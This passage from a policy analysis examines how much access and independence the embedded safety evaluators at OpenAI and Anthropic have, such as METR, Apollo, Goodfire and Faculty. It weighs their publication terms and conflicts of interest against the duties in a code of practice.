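Several researchers said OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that no evaluator could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such evaluations, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they could ask to speak to others. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*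 praised the choice of partners but noted that none would check whether OpenAI followed its own safety rules.

The critics are right that access to one training run, or to a list of approved colleagues, falls short of the employee-level access that was promised. It is still much more than the API access METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and it includes training data and internal records that no tester of that model is known to have seen.

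The rules on conversations with employees may matter most. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. But according to terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo cannot access the logs, Apollo cannot include the claim in its report. It can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

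Employees may also be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, but the dismissals could still make other employees wary of talking.

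### Are embedded evaluators independent?

The Code's test is whether an evaluator depends on the company or is under its control. Working in the company's office does not by itself mean an evaluator fails, and each evaluator has to be assessed separately.

METR has the strongest claim to independence. It does not accept payment for this work, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (free use of their models), according to METR's *Featured Research*. It also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably survive losing any one company's goodwill. Its terms with Anthropic protect its conclusions better than the agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol did.

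Apollo and Transluce probably qualify too, though less certainly. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI request redactions of confidential information but not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. However, Mother Jones reported that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of an evaluator's team. It is sensible security to reject someone who fails a background check, but rejecting someone for having criticised the company would come close to managing the evaluator, and outsiders couldn't tell which reason was behind a rejection.

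Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company whose models it tests has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. The Code does not mention possible acquisitions, so Goodfire's conflict-of-interest policy would have to cover this.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, shows the limits of the Code's definition. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. Given its size, Accenture can hardly depend on Anthropic's fees, so it might well pass the Code's financial test, but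 it has a commercial interest in Claude's success. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. That rule is better than one based only on dependence, and the AI Office could adopt it when it clarifies the Code.

In October, the companies considered preventing evaluators at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets. This could make matters worse. If the ban covered whole organisations and not just individuals, a small evaluator would have to rely on a single company for most of its access, and perhaps its income. Separate teams, like METR's at Anthropic, protect secrets without creating that dependence.

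Even a fully independent embedded evaluator would meet only part of the duty in Appendix 3.5. The work at OpenAI concerns alignment and monitoring, and SecureBio is reviewing a chapter of a report, not testing a model. A signatory that releases a flagship model in early 2027 will still need evaluators for biological risk, cyber offence and manipulation, unless an exemption applies.
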